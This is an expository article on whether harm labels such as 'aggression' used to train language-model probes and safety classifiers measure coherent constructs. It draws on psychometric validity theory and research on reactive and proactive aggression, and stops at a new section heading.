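# Construct validity of harmful-behaviour categories used to train and probe language models

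## What would it mean for a label such as "aggression" to be valid?

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a construct, meaning an attribute that people can't observe directly and must infer from indicators. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of anxiety, intelligence and personality. AI safety researchers now face the same problem with detectors that scan language models' inputs and outputs for "aggression", "toxicity" or "harmful" content. They train these detectors on texts already sorted under such labels. Each label names a harm category, a kind of harmful content or behaviour. Whether the label picks out one thing matters because people use the scores to make decisions and support claims. A company may withhold a reply because a detector scored it as harmful, and a researcher may use a similar score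 to claim that a model has an internal representation of aggression.

Different tools could plausibly label the sentence "Say that again and I'll break your jaw" aggressive, toxic or harmful, but these labels mean different things. "Aggressive" means that the speaker wants to hurt or frighten somebody. "Toxic" means that the sentence will probably make other people leave the conversation. "Harmful" is vaguer, and may mean that injury is likely to follow or only that a company's rules forbid the sentence. These properties don't always occur together. Polite instructions for poisoning a colleague are harmful but contain no hostile words, while "That was a bloody marvellous goal" would trip a strict profanity filter but threatens no one. If the line about the jaw comes from a screenplay, the character is aggressive but the screenwriter is not, and it is doubtful whether anything harmful has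 happened.

### From a label to a number

A detector is usually built from a contrast dataset, which contains one set of texts that the compiler judges to show the property and another that the compiler judges to lack it. A researcher might collect five hundred threats and insults from a forum, or ask a language model to write them, and contrast them with five hundred ordinary remarks. The researcher doesn't have to write down a definition of the property, so whatever differs between the two sets serves as the definition.

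A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a language model's internal activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. The researcher runs every text in the contrast dataset through the model and records the activations at one layer, say at the last word. Each text thus yields a vector **h** with perhaps several thousand entries. The probe is a matching list of weights **w**, plus a constant *b*, and its score for a text is

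*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding everything up. Fitting the probe means choosing weights that give the aggressive pile high scores and the ordinary pile low ones. The crudest recipe averages the activations in each pile and takes the difference between the two averages as **w**. Logistic regression is more careful: it turns *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself stays as it was. All the learning goes into the weights of the probe, which the researcher can then apply to new texts.

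A safety classifier is a separate model, often a language model, that reads text and labels it as harmful or safe, often by harm category. It doesn't need another model's activations, and its score describes only the text. People tend to read a probe's score as describing both the text and the model whose activations the probe uses, so a probe's score needs more evidence to support it. The meaning of both scores depends on the labels in the training examples.

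The usual performance measure for either tool is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Suppose three aggressive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The aggressive text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

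Nothing in that calculation refers to aggression. If every text in the aggressive pile contains a swearword and no ordinary text does, a program that counts swearwords will get a perfect 1. A label in a contrast dataset is nearly always a stand-in for something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) explains that accuracy and ROC curves can mislead when the outcome used in an evaluation is a stand-in, because they measure how well an algorithm predicts that outcome.

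### What validity attaches to

Personality testers faced this difficulty long before language models, because they wanted to measure attributes for which no existing criterion was adequate. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance, and asked what it takes to defend the claim that a test measures one.

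Cronbach and Meehl give an imaginary example in which test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if an investigator claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition instead. Further results make the ambition explanation look weak: X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations around a construct its nomological network, and they hold that the construct has no meaning apart from its place in that network. An aggression probe would need a similar network. For example, its score should rise when a polite threat replaces a polite request,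 but should not change when someone swears about the weather.

On this view, the human labels need validating too. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with their judgments, but nobody today would correct a thermometer by touch. A detector could likewise become a better measure of aggression than the labels used to train it. Showing this would require evidence beyond the labels, and very close agreement with them would be grounds for suspicion. Cronbach and Meehl regarded an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren as suspect, because real groups overlap. By that reasoning, an AUROC of 1.00 on a contrast dataset should prompt a search for some feature other than aggression that distinguishes the two sets of examples.

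Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, built a theory of validity around this idea. His 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a property of the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, rather than of the test itself. We therefore can't judge whether an aggression probe is valid until someone says how they mean to interpret its scores. The same score might be good evidence that a text contains a verbal attack, weak evidence that the writer means it, and no evidence that the model which produced the text would do anything violent. Validity is also a matter of degree, according to Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990). Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, but Messick used "score" for any coding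 of observed regularities, including those of objects and institutions, so his theory can be applied to texts and language models with little adaptation.

Messick describes two threats to construct validity and expects some of both in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A probe for aggression trained on insults written in capitals could easily have both problems, missing calmly worded threats and responding to capital letters even in harmless text.

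### The view that the attribute must exist

Construct validity became the orthodox view. Ramminger and Jacobs note in *Primacy of theory?*, a 2024 survey of the dispute, that the 2014 edition of the American testing standards largely adopts it. In the best-known dissent, *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a stricter definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations with other measures do not determine whether a test is valid, and researchers need to study how the attribute affects the scores.

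Ramminger and Jacobs compare the two views using one item from a conscientiousness questionnaire. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl predicts that answers to the item will correlate with punctuality, then tests the prediction. A follower of Borsboom first wants an account of how conscientiousness produces the answer. For example, conscientious people might read the item closely, notice an ambiguity in it, and so answer differently from everyone else. Relying on correlation alone can also lead to absurd conclusions. A metre stick still measures length when all the rods it is held against are the same length, even though the correlation between reading and length is then undefined because neither varies.

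On the causal view, there may be no valid measure of "harmful". If the word stands for a list of things that a company prohibits, from bomb recipes to medical misinformation, there may be no single attribute that could cause scores to vary. "Aggression" is more likely to name such an attribute, but a probe for it is valid only if aggression causes its scores to vary. Where threats and swearing occur together, a probe that responds only to swearing will correlate with aggression even though aggression doesn't cause its scores. Borsboom has since adopted a different account of psychological attributes, and it is doubtful that many of them would pass the 2004 test. But as Ramminger and Jacobs observe, both sides of the debate require a theory of the attribute before anyone can judge the measure. A contrast dataset comes with no such theory, so its validity is hard to establish on either view.

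### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Most researchers use the working method that Campbell and Fiske set out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), four years after Cronbach and Meehl. It requires two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a visible difference between scores on measures of different constructs. Testers had long rejected tests that agreed too little with other measures of the same construct, but Campbell and Fiske stress that too much agreement with a measure of something else is just as damaging.

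They also point out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so some of the variation in its scores, called method variance, comes from the method. Raters, for instance, let their general liking for a person influence every judgement. Campbell and Fiske cite Edward Thorndike's complaint in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality should not have correlated as highly as .63. Researchers who study only one trait or use only one method can't separate trait variance from method variance. To do that, they need a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

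An invented example with two traits, aggression and profanity, shows how to read such a table. A researcher fits one probe for each trait, using separate contrast datasets, and applies both probes to a thousand new texts. Human raters score the same texts for both traits. Each text then has four scores, and the correlations among them might look like this, with each measure's reliability (its agreement with itself when repeated) in parentheses.

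| | Aggression, probe | Profanity, probe | Aggression, raters | Profanity, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggression, probe** | (.90) | | | |
| **Profanity, probe** | .30 | (.92) | | |
| **Aggression, raters** | .65 | .22 | (.85) | |
| **Profanity, raters** | .25 | .75 | .35 | (.90) |

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion is that different methods should agree on the same trait. Here the correlations between methods are .65 for aggression and .75 for profanity, both well above zero, so there is convergent evidence. They should also exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, and they do, since those are only .22 and .25. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They do, since those are .30 for the probes and .35 for the raters. Another requirement, that the traits relate to each other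 in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits to mean much. The raters' .35 is not a problem, because people who threaten often swear and some correlation between the two traits is expected.

Now keep the texts and the raters, and swap in two other probes.

| | Aggression, probe | Profanity, probe | Aggression, raters | Profanity, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggression, probe** | (.90) | | | |
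| **Profanity, probe** | .84 | (.92) | | |
| **Aggression, raters** | .38 | .36 | (.85) | |
| **Profanity, raters** | .40 | .45 | .35 | (.90) |

The aggression probe's scores correlate with the profanity probe's scores (.84) almost as highly as the aggression probe's own reliability (.90). They also correlate slightly more with the raters' profanity scores (.40) than with their aggression scores (.38). Something the two probes share, perhaps a casual style that ran through the positive examples in both contrast datasets, affects their scores much more than the trait each ought to measure. Either probe could still have an AUROC of 0.97 on its own contrast dataset. A researcher who published only the .38 could present it as modest support, which is why Campbell and Fiske thought single values taken from the table were deceptive.

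Real tables often look like the bad one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1930s study that measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, using both peer ratings and a word-association test. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while the two methods' measures of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. Even a set of ratings that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best in psychology at the time had problems. In that study, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and self-rated assertiveness correlated .46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness but .48 with their ratings of talkativeness. The standard is therefore demanding, and a harm detector that falls a little short of it has a shortcoming also found in well-regarded psychological measures. Researchers have recently begun to compute such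 tables for AI safety benchmarks.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Two probes that use the same contrast dataset and differ only in layer are close to the reliability end. Their agreement shows that the probe is stable, but it is little evidence that the probe measures aggression. Two contrast datasets that the same language model wrote from similar prompts are hardly independent either.

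When different methods disagree, the researcher cannot tell why from the table alone. Perhaps neither method works, or only one does, or, as Campbell and Fiske add, the trait may not be a single thing. Discriminant evidence is also limited, because it can rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to test. A probe that separates aggression from profanity may still confuse aggression with sarcasm.

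Coston turns a simpler version of the discriminant check into a statistical test for a single algorithm. The evaluator names one outcome that the algorithm may legitimately predict and another that it must not, recalibrates the predictions separately for each so that differences in base rates do not distort the comparison, and compares the average errors. The algorithm passes only if its error is demonstrably larger for the forbidden outcome. In an admissions example, it passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid false reassurance and can fail to pass an algorithm that does distinguish the two outcomes. For an aggression detector, the forbidden outcome could be the presence of a swearword.

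### One name for two things, two names for one

These tables help to catch two mistakes that psychologists have named. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two different things because it has two names.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the jingle fallacy, though not under that name, with the word "aggressiveness". Suppose A uses it to mean open assault on others, while B also counts hostile reactions that a person represses. Evidence that persuades B that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade A that it does not. More data cannot settle their disagreement, which is about the meaning of the word. Two research groups that each publish an "aggression" dataset, one full of threats and the other full of sneering, also disagree about the word, but they may never notice.

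The George Washington Social Intelligence Test is an example of the jangle fallacy. Robert Thorndike examined it in 1936 alongside a test of general mental alertness, and Campbell and Fiske later rearranged part of his data into a matrix with memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests. Different social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but with alertness subtests of a different kind at .29 to .40. On these figures, "social intelligence" was not a separate dimension, despite its separate name. The problem persists. Wang and Sharma (2026), in *AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments*, cite several studies from 2025 in which researchers used language models to find overlap and inconsistent naming among psychological scales.

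Low agreement between measures that share a name suggests jingle, and high agreement between measures with different names suggests jangle. Neither result is proof, because a poor instrument can produce the same numbers. In the second invented table, the two probes are nearly interchangeable, but the raters easily distinguished aggression from profanity, so the duplication is in the probes rather than the concepts.

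### From the concept to the measurement

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary to machine learning in a 2021 paper. Coston credits that paper, among others, with the argument that computing systems often assess unobservable things through observable proxies, and that a mismatch between the two can do harm. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the vocabulary to generative AI, adapting a framework from political science that distinguishes four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, specific enough to determine which observable things count. The measurement instruments are tools such as classifiers, annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting numbers.

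Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, a team might choose particular groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and list linguistic patterns that demean them, like equating a group with an animal or a disease. The extent of demeaning text in an output is the number of times these patterns occur in it. The team then builds an instrument to count them, which might be a panel of trained annotators with written guidelines or a classifier that looks for the same patterns. The counts are the measurements.

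Keeping the levels apart helps a team find the source of a problem. If the annotators and the classifier work from the same list of patterns and disagree, one of the instruments is at fault. If they work from different definitions, the definitions may be at fault. The separation also lets people contribute without reading code. Someone with a disability, for example, may object that the list leaves out being called "inspirational". For discriminant evidence, Wallach and colleagues propose comparing the counts with measures of hostility and of negative sentiment on the same outputs. They count a very strong relation as a warning, and also a very weak one, since demeaning text is often hostile and the scores should be related.

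They argue that machine learning practice tends to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms and leave crowdworkers to decide the rest, such as whether a factually true generalization about a group counts. A contrast dataset for aggression is built the same way. Someone with the word in mind collects two sets of text and fits a probe, but never writes down a definition that a critic could examine.

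Testing a probe on held-out labelled examples may be enough validation when only the labels matter, as when a company wants to reproduce its own moderators' decisions. But it doesn't justify reading the probe's score as a measure of aggression. Wallach and colleagues call this kind of test "a single, very narrow definition of validity", and add that common use of a set of labels doesn't show that anyone validated them. Measuring aggression requires a systematized concept, which can draw on psychology. Psychologists have spent decades dividing aggression into types, for example separating angry retaliation from aggression for calculated gain, and debating whether the divisions hold.

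## How many things do psychologists mean by aggression?

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm another person who wants to avoid the harm. This excludes accidents, and also dentistry, because the patient has agreed to it. The definition still covers acts as different as a punch, a malicious rumour and a contract killing, so psychologists have long tried to divide aggression into kinds.

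Psychologists divide aggression by form (what the aggressor does) or by function (why they do it). Forms include physical aggression, such as hitting and kicking; verbal aggression, such as insults and threats; and relational aggression, which damages somebody's friendships or reputation. By function, aggression is either reactive, an angry response to a provocation or threat, or proactive, a deliberate act that serves a further goal such as money or status. Physical, verbal and relational aggression can each be reactive or proactive.

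| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | Shoving a boy who has just mocked you | Shoving a boy to take his place in the queue |
| **Verbal** | Swearing at a driver who cut in | Threatening a classmate to get lunch money |
| **Relational** | Spreading a rumour about a friend who betrayed you | Spreading a rumour about a rival for team captain |

"Say that again and I'll break your jaw" belongs in the middle row on the left, because the speaker is responding to something the other person said. A test or dataset labelled "aggression" might cover all six cells or only that one.

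Psychologists who divide aggression by function also propose a different cause for each kind. Polman, Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Distinction between Reactive and Proactive Aggression*, trace the reactive kind to the frustration-aggression model of 1939, in which a blocked goal makes people angry and anger makes them more ready to attack. They trace the proactive kind to social learning, in which a child sees that threats work, tries them, and keeps using them if they succeed. If both accounts are right, the two kinds should have different histories and need different treatment. For example, anger management would do little for a child who calmly threatens classmates to get their lunch money.

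### Acts, feelings and attitudes

Children who are directly aggressive (hitting, open insults) also tend to be indirectly aggressive (gossip, exclusion). *Direct and Indirect Aggression During Childhood and Adolescence* (Card, Stucky and colleagues, 2008) combined 148 studies and found a correlation of .76 between the two. But direct aggression was more strongly associated with conduct problems and poor peer relations, and indirect aggression with anxiety and low mood. Boys were more directly aggressive than girls, but the sexes hardly differed in indirect aggression. A dataset of only fights and threats would therefore be misleading about which sex is more aggressive.

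The best-known questionnaire for adults is Arnold Buss and Mark Perry's *The Aggression Questionnaire* (1992). Respondents rate how well each of 29 statements describes them. Buss and Perry used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and found four groups: physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. The physical items cover things such as hitting back and the urge to strike somebody. The anger items are about losing one's temper, and the hostility items are about resentment and suspicion, such as wondering what people want when they are unusually nice.

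Only two of these four are acts. Anger is a feeling and hostility is an attitude, so a resentful person who never harms anyone would still get a fairly high total score. Buss and Perry included all four because they regarded anger as the link between hostile thoughts and aggressive acts, and they recommended looking at the separate scales as well as the total. But a researcher who uses only the total, or who borrows the questionnaire's themes to test a language model, may be measuring mostly bad temper. The questionnaire also has no scale for aggression that serves a practical goal, so a calm extortionist could answer the anger and hostility items truthfully and score low on both.

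Other instruments combine the two divisions. The Peer Conflict Scale has 40 items and four scales: reactive overt, reactive relational, proactive overt and proactive relational. Its designers wanted each item to cover both what a young person does and why. *Assessing the Forms and Functions of Aggression using Self-Report* examined the instrument in 855 adolescents from schools, detention and residential care.

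### The Reactive-Proactive Aggression Questionnaire

In 2006, Adrian Raine and colleagues published the most widely used measure of function. It has 23 items, 11 reactive and 12 proactive, and respondents answer each with 0 (never), 1 (sometimes) or 2 (often). One reactive item is about damaging things because one felt mad, and one proactive item is about vandalizing something for fun. *The Effect of Childhood Poly-Victimization on Adulthood Aggression* gives another pair as examples, a reactive item about yelling at others who annoyed you and a proactive item about yelling to make others do things for you.

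Several groups have checked whether the items form two scales. They use confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which items should go together, then compares the correlations this grouping implies with those in the data. Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2019), in *Brain structures and functional connectivity associated with individual differences*, gave the questionnaire to 240 young adults in China. For the Chinese version they cite a comparative fit index of .96, where 1 is perfect, and an error of approximation of .056, where 0 is perfect. Both are good by the usual conventions. In Singapore, *Factor Structure and Invariance of the Reactive and Proactive Aggression Questionnaire* (2015) found that two factors fitted the answers of 1,027 adolescents better than one. Cima, Raine and colleagues, in *Validation of the Dutch Reactive Proactive Questionnaire (RPQ)*, found the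 same two factors among 845 people, some of them criminal offenders.

The better fit of a two-factor model doesn't show what the two factors are. In *(418) Reactive and Proactive Aggression Questionnaire*, a version for parents, five of the 11 reactive items begin with the words "Become angry", and a sixth asks about temper tantrums. Becoming angry after losing a game is not aggression under the usual definition, since it need not involve harming anyone. So the two factors might separate reactive from proactive aggression, or they might partly separate a feeling from a set of acts, and a two-factor model would fit better than a one-factor model in either case.

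The correlation between the reactive and proactive scales depends partly on who answers them. It was only .41 in Zhu and colleagues' sample, perhaps partly because these young adults reported very little proactive aggression. The men averaged 1.07 points out of a possible 24 and the women 0.92, compared with more than 8 out of 22 on the reactive scale. When most people score close to zero, scores vary little, which limits how strongly the scale can correlate with any other. The scale may also become less reliable. In *Community Violence Exposure and Conduct Problems in Children and Adolescents*, the proactive items had an internal consistency of .85 among adolescents with conduct disorder but only .67 among healthy controls.

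### When both scales contain the same act

It depends even more on how the items are written. Kenneth Dodge and John Coie introduced a teacher questionnaire in 1987 that is now the most widely used in research on children. One of its reactive items describes a child who strikes back when teased, and one of its proactive items describes a child who uses physical force to dominate. A teacher who remembers Tom mainly as a boy who hits people will probably agree with both. *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?* (van Dijk, Hubbard and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the items "hits when angry" and "hits for fun", which both include hitting.

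Polman and colleagues combined 51 samples, totalling 17,965 children and adolescents, and found an average correlation of .64 between reactive and proactive aggression. Individual correlations ranged from −.10 to .89, and differences in method accounted for most of the explainable variation.

| How researchers measured the two kinds | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires that mix form and function | 37 | .72 |
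| Questionnaires that separate them | 3 | .42 |
| A competitive laboratory game | 4 | .45 |
| Direct observation of behaviour | 7 | .20 |

These rows compare different children, but Price and Dodge (1989) measured the same children in two ways. The correlation was .83 when teachers filled in questionnaires and .05 when observers recorded behaviour. In a study where teachers were told about the distinction, the correlation was still .82.

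The second row of the table is weaker than it looks because it averages correlations of −.10, .18 and .85. Questionnaires that try to separate form from function evidently don't all succeed. The −.10 comes from Todd Little and colleagues, who tried in a 2003 article to disentangle the "whys" of aggression from the "whats". Card and Little (2006) made the same argument about the wider literature in *Proactive and reactive aggression in childhood and adolescence*, a meta-analysis of how each kind relates to children's adjustment. They conclude that the high correlation between the two kinds appears to be an artifact of traditional measurement.

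Some of the artifact surely comes from mistakes, as when a teacher reads only the first half of an item, but a high correlation can also arise when everybody answers accurately. In a hypothetical group of eight children, four attack someone twice a month and four do so 20 times a month. Within each set of four, anger plays a part in either 30% or 70% of a child's attacks, and hope of gain plays a part in either 30% or 70%, with one child for each combination. (An attack can have both motives, so the percentages needn't add up to 100.) The correlation between the two percentages is zero.

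Now count attacks instead. If a child makes *F* attacks, and *p* and *q* are the shares that involve anger and gain, the two counts are

*R* = *Fp* and *P* = *Fq*.

Both counts contain *F*. Because *F*, *p* and *q* are independent here, the covariance of the counts is the average of *p* times the average of *q* times the variance of *F*, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 81 = 20.25. Each count has a variance of 28.33, so the correlation is 20.25/28.33, or about .71. This correctly measures whether children who commit many angry attacks also commit many calculated ones, but it is a bad measure of whether the two motives are related.

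Polman and colleagues later designed a questionnaire that measures how often a child is aggressive separately from why. The teacher first rates how often the child did each of seven things in the past month, such as kicking, name-calling and gossiping. For each one the child did, the teacher then rates how often it was for reactive reasons ("because this child was angry") and for proactive ones ("because this child takes pleasure in it"). A child who kicked someone once in anger can therefore get the same score for reactive motives as a child who did so every day.

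Van Dijk and colleagues analysed three Dutch samples that had used this instrument and found correlations between the two motives of −.003 among 228 schoolchildren, .36 among 115 boys in special education and .12 among 123 young psychiatric outpatients. The highest correlation comes from the only sample in which teachers rated motives for all of a child's aggression at once, not separately for each act. One would expect a combined rating to raise the correlation, but the boys also differed from the other children in age and diagnosis, so it may not be the reason.

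Unreliable motive scales might account for some of the drop in these correlations, but not for most of it. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, and the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both scales had a reliability of only .70, a true correlation of .72 would come out at about .50, still far from −.003. A likelier complication is that teachers may treat the reasons as competing explanations, so that blaming anger for a fight makes them less inclined to blame anything else.

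"Proactive" also has more than one meaning, since some researchers use it for taking objects and others for bullying and intimidation. In Polman and colleagues' data, reactive aggression correlated .74 with proactive aggression where the term meant bullying, but only .36 where it meant the pursuit of practical gain. These groups of studies also used different instruments, so the gap isn't due only to the difference in meaning. Still, a reader who saw "proactive aggression" in two abstracts could easily commit the jingle fallacy and assume that both measured the same thing. The newer teacher questionnaire has the same problem, since its proactive items cover dominance and intimidation but not material gain.

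### Watching children and giving them buttons

Observation separates the two kinds of aggression most cleanly. Polman and colleagues argue that observers can tell what an act is for from what came before it, how it was done and what followed. For example, a child who goes red and swings at someone who has just pushed him looks different from one who calmly walks over, takes a toy and leaves. But the seven observational results came from only three studies, all of children no older than nine. Observers also see few episodes, usually in one setting, so a child who shows one kind may have had no opportunity to show the other.

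A more basic difference is that observers classify acts, while most questionnaires describe people. Reactive and proactive acts could be quite different and still occur in the same children, just as people with colds often both sneeze and cough. So a low correlation in one kind of study doesn't necessarily contradict a high one in the other.

Laboratory tasks also record acts, but under artificial conditions. In the game that Polman and colleagues included, a child plays pinball against an unseen, fictitious opponent. One button supposedly tilts the opponent's machine, which helps the child win, so researchers count pressing it as proactive aggression. The other supposedly blasts the opponent with an unpleasant noise, which brings the child no advantage, so they count pressing it as reactive. Presses of the two buttons correlated at .45 on average.

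That number is lower than the one for questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the methods agree. Convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense would require that the children who press the noise button are also the ones whom teachers rate as reactive, and a correlation between two buttons can't show that. Polman and colleagues call the task's validity questionable. The instructions permit both buttons, so a child may press them as part of the game, without wanting to hurt anybody, and in 2007 it was still unclear how the presses related to real aggression among peers. Researchers therefore can't assume that laboratory tasks and questionnaires agree without testing it.

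### What the kinds predict

If reactive and proactive aggression are different, they should relate differently to other things. Polman and colleagues list many such differences. Reactively aggressive children more often have histories of physical abuse, attention problems and trouble with peers, and they tend to think that someone who bumped into them did it on purpose. Proactively aggressive children expect aggression to benefit them. In adolescent boys, proactive aggression predicted delinquency and the violence that goes with it, while reactive aggression predicted later violence towards girlfriends.

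The pattern fits the theories well, but the differences are small. Card and Little examined six areas of adjustment, including delinquency, peer relations and emotional problems. Reactive aggression was more strongly related to most of them, but the difference was too small for most single studies to detect. In *Psychopathic Traits and Reactive-Proactive Aggression in a Large Community Sample* (Perenc and Radochonski, 2013), teachers rated 9,415 Polish pupils. Psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, should go mainly with proactive aggression, the cold-blooded kind. They correlated .375 with proactive aggression and .308 with reactive, which means they shared only about a seventh of their variance with the first and a tenth with the second. The same teacher supplied all the ratings for a pupil, which may have raised both correlations.

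Researchers often try to sharpen the contrast between reactive and proactive aggression by statistically removing one from the other, which can change the result. *Anger provocation increases limbic and decreases medial prefrontal cortex connectivity* compared violent offenders with non-offenders on Raine's questionnaire. The offenders averaged much higher on both reactive aggression (14.67 against 5.17) and proactive aggression (7.62 against 1.00). The proactive difference was no longer significant after adjustment for reactive scores (*p* = .07), but the reactive difference remained significant after the opposite adjustment. The offenders still showed unusually high proactive aggression. The adjustment removed the part of it that overlapped statistically with their reactive aggression, and what remains may not be what anyone means by proactive aggression.

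Residual scores also make biological findings hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues found that people with higher proactive scores, after the reactive part was removed, had denser grey matter in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. An earlier study of 104 adolescent twins found the opposite relation in a nearby region. Zhu and colleagues suggest that brain development between adolescence and adulthood may explain the reversal. They may be right, but two studies with opposite results are poor evidence that proactive aggression is linked to a distinct pattern in the brain.

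### Are there reactive and proactive people?

Clinicians may also want to know whether aggressive children fall into distinct types. Latent profile analysis sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. For years, studies using this method found children who were mainly reactive and children who were high on both kinds of aggression, but none who were mainly proactive. Lohbeck describes a typical study, in which Smeets and colleagues sorted 587 adolescents into four profiles, all with less proactive than reactive aggression.

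In *Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Children and Adolescents*, Lohbeck (2022) divided reactive aggression into angry outbursts and fighting in self-defence, and proactive aggression into taking things and exercising power. Among 1,468 German pupils aged 9 to 18, these four factors fitted better than two. But the pupils fell into three profiles that differed mainly in severity, and those who scored high on one kind of aggression also scored high on the others. Pupils reported how often they had done things such as hitting someone just for fun, so frequency affects scores on all four scales, as it did in the example of the eight children.

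van Dijk and colleagues used the questionnaire that takes frequency out, and a mainly proactive group appeared. They put a child in it if the child's proactive motives were more than one and a half times as strong as the reactive ones. It contained 24% of the schoolchildren, 10% of the boys in special education and 16% of the young outpatients. Changing the cut-off to anything from 1.25 to 2 left the overall conclusion the same.

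The evidence for this group is weaker in the clinical samples than in the school sample. Researchers compare such models using indices that balance fit against complexity. In both clinical samples, a model without a proactive group scored best on the BIC, the index that penalizes complexity most heavily. Van Dijk and colleagues relied on two other indices. They also compared the groups on 34 measures that should differ between them, but only seven did, all based on reports from teachers or classmates. None of the 17 measures based on reports from parents or the children themselves differed between the groups. Since teachers also supplied the motive ratings, the groups may partly reflect how a child behaves at school, or how teachers see the child. In two of the samples, teachers reported fewer symptoms of attention deficit and hyperactivity in the reactive group than in another group, the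 opposite of the prediction.

### The case against two kinds

Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that psychologists should give up the distinction. Their article, *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, uses the older names for roughly the same pair. They object that many acts have several motives, and that the dichotomy groups anger with impulse and calculation with calm, although these features can occur separately. Suppose a man whose brother was beaten up waits three weeks, then burns down the attacker's shop. He was provoked and is furious, but he planned the fire carefully and expects it to keep the attacker's gang away from his family, so his act doesn't fit neatly into either category.

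A later review supports part of this. In *Similarities and Differences in Impulsive/Premeditated and Reactive/Proactive Bimodal Classifications of Aggression*, Babcock, Tharp and colleagues (2014) asked whether "impulsive" means the same as "reactive", and "premeditated" the same as "proactive". They found much overlap, for instance in how the types relate to psychopathy, but also enough differences to conclude that the two classifications are conceptually and empirically distinct. Researchers who treat the pairs as synonyms confuse whether an act was planned with whether it was provoked.

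Mixed motives are less of a problem for the distinction than Bushman and Anderson suggest, as long as an act can belong to more than one category. The arsonist can score high on both anger and gain, just as a person can be both tall and heavy. Van Dijk and colleagues' data support this reading, since models in which a child has only one kind of motive fitted worse than models in which one kind predominates, and none of the young outpatients was purely reactive. So the case against the dichotomy is good, but the case against measuring the two motives separately is much weaker.

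The quadripartite violence typology takes the objection further and sorts violence into four types, according to whether the aggressor acts on impulse or with control and whether the motive is aversive or appetitive. An aggressor with an aversive motive wants to be rid of a threat or grievance, while one with an appetitive motive wants something pleasant. A man who lashes out in a panic is impulsive and aversive, and one who starts a brawl for the thrill of it is impulsive and appetitive. A robber who plans a raid is controlled and appetitive. The arsonist, who did not fit naturally into the old scheme, is controlled and aversive.

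*The quadripartite violence typology* (2025) tested a questionnaire for these types, the Angry Aggression Scale, on 606 Dutch adults. The four-factor model fitted well and held for both sexes, and the scales related to anger, impulsivity and psychopathy largely as the researchers had predicted in their preregistered plan. For most of these outcomes, the new scale also added information beyond what existing aggression questionnaires provided. These results are encouraging, but all the measures were self-reports, so people's willingness to admit to bad behaviour could have affected all of them. The participants came from a university and an online panel, so probably few had ever planned a violent crime such as robbery. The four factors, like Lohbeck's, also partly reflect the researchers' decision to write four sets of items.

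Psychologists have decent evidence that aggression includes related but distinguishable kinds, though they agree much less on how many. Reactive and proactive aggression look distinct when questionnaires measure motive separately from the act, and nearly indistinguishable when the items for both kinds include the same act, such as hitting. Anyone who collects texts under the label "aggression" also has to choose whether to separate motive from act.

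## What is in the datasets labelled "aggression"?

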